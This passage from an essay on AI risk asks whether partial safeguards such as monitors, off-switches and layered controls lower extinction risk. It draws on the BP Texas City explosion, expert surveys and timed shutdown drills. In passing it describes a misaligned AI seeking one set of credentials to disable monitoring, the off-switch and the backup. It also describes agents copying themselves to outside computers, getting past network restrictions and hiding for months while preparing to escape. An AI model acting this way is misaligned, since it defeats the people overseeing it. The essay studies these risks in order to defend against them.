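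Companies may be losing this independence by using AI to check AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers what happens when similar models write software, defend it and test it. Because the models can share weaknesses, the first can introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third doesn't test for. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that models judging other models favour those similar to themselves. If this pattern continues, individual AI monitors could improve yet add less protection.

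Safeguards that fail independently in accidents may fail together under attack, as the rungs of the shutdown ladder may. A misaligned system could search for one set of credentials that controls the monitoring software, the off-switch and the backup. When estimating takeover risk, it is therefore safer to assume that digital safeguards on the same network will fail together unless someone has shown otherwise.

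### Does preventing small accidents prevent the largest?

Many people expect that reducing small AI failures will also reduce the chance of a catastrophe. People in workplace safety have long reasoned similarly. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and inferred that reducing the less serious accidents at the bottom would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

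Heinrich's ratio described groups of similar accidents. If a broken step would trip 330 people, repairing it prevents both the bruises and the broken hip. But managers often applied the ratio to all the accidents at a site, where a cut finger and an explosion may have unrelated causes.

Later evidence is mixed. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found a negative correlation between fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction, the opposite of what the triangle predicts. But Yorio and Moore (2018) studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found that those with more of the less serious injuries were also more likely to have a death. The triangle seems to hold only in some settings, so we can't assume that it holds for AI.

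The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City shows how it can fail. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapour and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). In its 2007 statement on the report, the Board called the explosion the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990.

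The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP judged its safety record by injuries to individuals, from causes such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. Such injuries are a poor measure of "process safety", the work of keeping dangerous materials under control. A separate panel chaired by James Baker, the former US Secretary of State, found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable at its American refineries.

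*The US Chemical Safety Board* (2019) lists the root causes that the Board identified, including that BP rewarded personal safety rather than process safety and that the refinery didn't encourage people to report bad news. A fall in the number of reports could therefore mean either that fewer things were going wrong or that fewer people were reporting them.

The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. The Board's report, quoted by CBS News, says this reduced attention to "less frequent, but catastrophic, process safety incidents". The agency carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005.

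BP was not unusual. EHS Today's *CSB critical lessons from 2005 BP Texas City refinery explosion ignored* reports that Rafael Moure-Eraso, a later chair of the Board, said several investigations had found companies watching injury rates while virtually overlooking failed shutdown systems and weak barriers against leaks. He supported measuring the barriers themselves, for instance by recording whether staff checked critical equipment on time.

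An AI company could make BP's mistake by counting how often its chatbot gives offensive or inaccurate answers. A large fall in these answers would be welcome, but it would be almost no evidence that the company could stop an agent that was copying itself to outside computers. A government that ranked AI companies by user complaints might send its inspectors to the wrong place, as the refinery's regulator did.

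Small accidents are informative about extinction risk when they involve the same steps as a large one. An agent that gets past a network restriction to finish a harmless task has found a gap that a misaligned agent could also use, so closing the gap protects against both. When an AI tool recommends the wrong drug dose, the error probably has no such connection to an AI takeover. Safeguards against dosing errors are worth having because they protect patients, but their success isn't evidence of lower extinction risk.

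### What expert surveys can and can't say

Direct evidence is scarce, so researchers have asked experts how well AI safeguards would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts, who judged 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

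Three measures did best: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, independent audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of the experts agreed that these would be effective against each of the four risks, and more than 40% included them in their preferred combination of measures. The experts gave mixed ratings to prohibiting high-stakes applications, the closest of the 27 measures to a use ban.

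The experts had to assume that companies and governments would carry out each measure well, so the survey leaves out one of the most likely reasons for failure. Only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and the four risks in the survey don't include AI takeover. The survey also measured how many experts agreed that a measure is effective, not how much risk they thought it would remove. Audits could get 100% agreement even if every expert expected them to reduce a risk by only 1%.

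Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked a different question and got much gloomier results. For their RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts doubted that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more doubtful about feasibility over the three rounds. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

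They considered rewards for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards, the most promising. They ranked mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors last. Uuk and colleagues' experts favoured independent audits. The two results are compatible, because audits might work well if companies submitted to them, even if a law forcing companies to do so would be undesirable or unlikely to pass.

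An estimate of a proposed safeguard should account for both how much risk it would remove and how likely it is to take effect. If an off-switch law would remove 1.08 points of risk but has a 30% chance of taking effect, the proposal removes about 0.32 points in expectation. The RAND panel was small and entirely American. It answered before the AI incidents of 2026, so its pessimism about federal action may be out of date.

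In the largest recent survey, by Saeri and colleagues, experts estimated that "pragmatic mitigations" would together cut the five-year chance of a catastrophe caused by dangerous AI capabilities from 21.5% to 12%. For misalignment, they estimated a fall from 17% to 9%. Both estimated reductions are nearly half, several times larger than the reduction in the worked example.

There are good reasons not to use those reductions to estimate how much partial safeguards lower the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described "pragmatic mitigations" only briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. Some experts may have included better training methods or limits on capability. The study didn't ask which mitigations would work. Risks that started higher also had more room to fall, so a large drop doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce.

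The estimate also depends on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, instead of one million, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from who was asked, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Even 800 million deaths is far short of extinction.

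Catalogues of safeguards don't measure their combined effect. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts the measures proposed in other documents into categories, but it doesn't evaluate their effectiveness, their cost or how they interact. Whether ten modest safeguards add up to a strong defence depends on how they interact.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Timed shutdown drills would be among the cheapest ways to improve on guesswork. A company could raise a realistic alert without warning its staff, then record how long they take to notice it, decide what to do, stop the system and confirm that no copies are still running. OpenAI took five and a half hours to act on its alert of 19 July 2026, which gives one real figure for comparison. An off-switch that works on a passive system may fail if the system resists, so some drills should include a team that plays the AI and tries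 to obstruct the shutdown.

A few successful drills would be weak evidence that an off-switch is reliable. If a company ran 30 drills without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 drills without a failure. Drills also can't measure how a switch would perform against a system much more capable than any that exists, so they are more useful for finding unreliable switches than for confirming that a switch is reliable.

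Real incidents can show whether layers of safeguards fail independently. In July 2026, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents after OpenAI's own controls had failed. This is modest evidence for using layers, since the agents were not trying to take over. Investigators should publish which safeguards failed in each incident, which held and whether the failures had a common cause, because a count of incidents doesn't show this.

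Evidence about coverage is harder to get but more important. If misaligned systems tend to make early, clumsy attempts to gain access or avoid oversight, people will have chances to stop them. If tests or investigations reveal systems that behaved well for months while preparing to escape, the estimate of the off-switch's coverage should fall sharply. The absence of incidents is ambiguous, because people would see none whether systems were safe or hiding successfully.

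Forecasters could also estimate extinction risk with and without a particular policy. The question would need careful wording, because a law is more likely to pass when the world is already in danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a frightening AI incident. Without an off-switch law, extinction risk is 12% if the incident happens and 5% if it doesn't, and the law would reduce either figure by a tenth. Congress has an 80% chance of passing the law after an incident but only a 10% chance otherwise.

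In this invented case, extinction risk is about 8.7% in the futures with the law and 5.4% in those without it. The law reduces the risk in every future where it passes, but these figures make it look as though the law greatly increases the risk. Researchers could avoid this mistake by asking for separate forecasts with and without an incident, or by asking forecasters to imagine that a lottery decided whether the law passed.

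Another drawback of extinction forecasts is that nobody would be left to score one that came true. It would help to also ask the same forecasters about nearer events, such as whether a developer will stop a misbehaving agent within an hour of an alert. Their accuracy on those questions would give some indication of how far to trust their extinction forecasts.

The table sets out what each kind of evidence could show. The last column gives the part of the estimate that it would change.

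| Observation | Would suggest that partial safeguards lower extinction risk | Would suggest that they barely lower it | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, timed shutdown drills | Staff stop the system and every copy on time, even when testers resist | Staff miss the deadline, or copies survive | Effectiveness |
| Serious AI incidents | One safeguard stops the system after another has failed | A single weakness defeats several safeguards | Independence of layers |
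| Attempts by AI systems to escape control | Early, visible attempts by systems that people can still stop | Long concealment, or escape within minutes | Coverage |
| What follows a shutdown | No other system causes the same danger for years | Another developer's system does so within months | Bypass |
| Repairs after minor escapes | Serious escapes become rarer too | Minor escapes become rarer but serious ones don't | Coverage |
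| Border clashes involving autonomous weapons | Fighting escalates before leaders can intervene, and states that obey a ban avoid this | Leaders contain the clashes, or crises escalate just as often under a ban | Coverage and bypass of a weapons ban |
| Companies with tested off-switches | They release systems no faster than before | They release riskier systems because they trust the switch | Initial risk |
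| Forecasts conditional on a policy | Forecasters with good records expect clearly lower extinction risk if the policy is in force | Their forecasts hardly move, or rise even after allowing for why the policy passed | The total |
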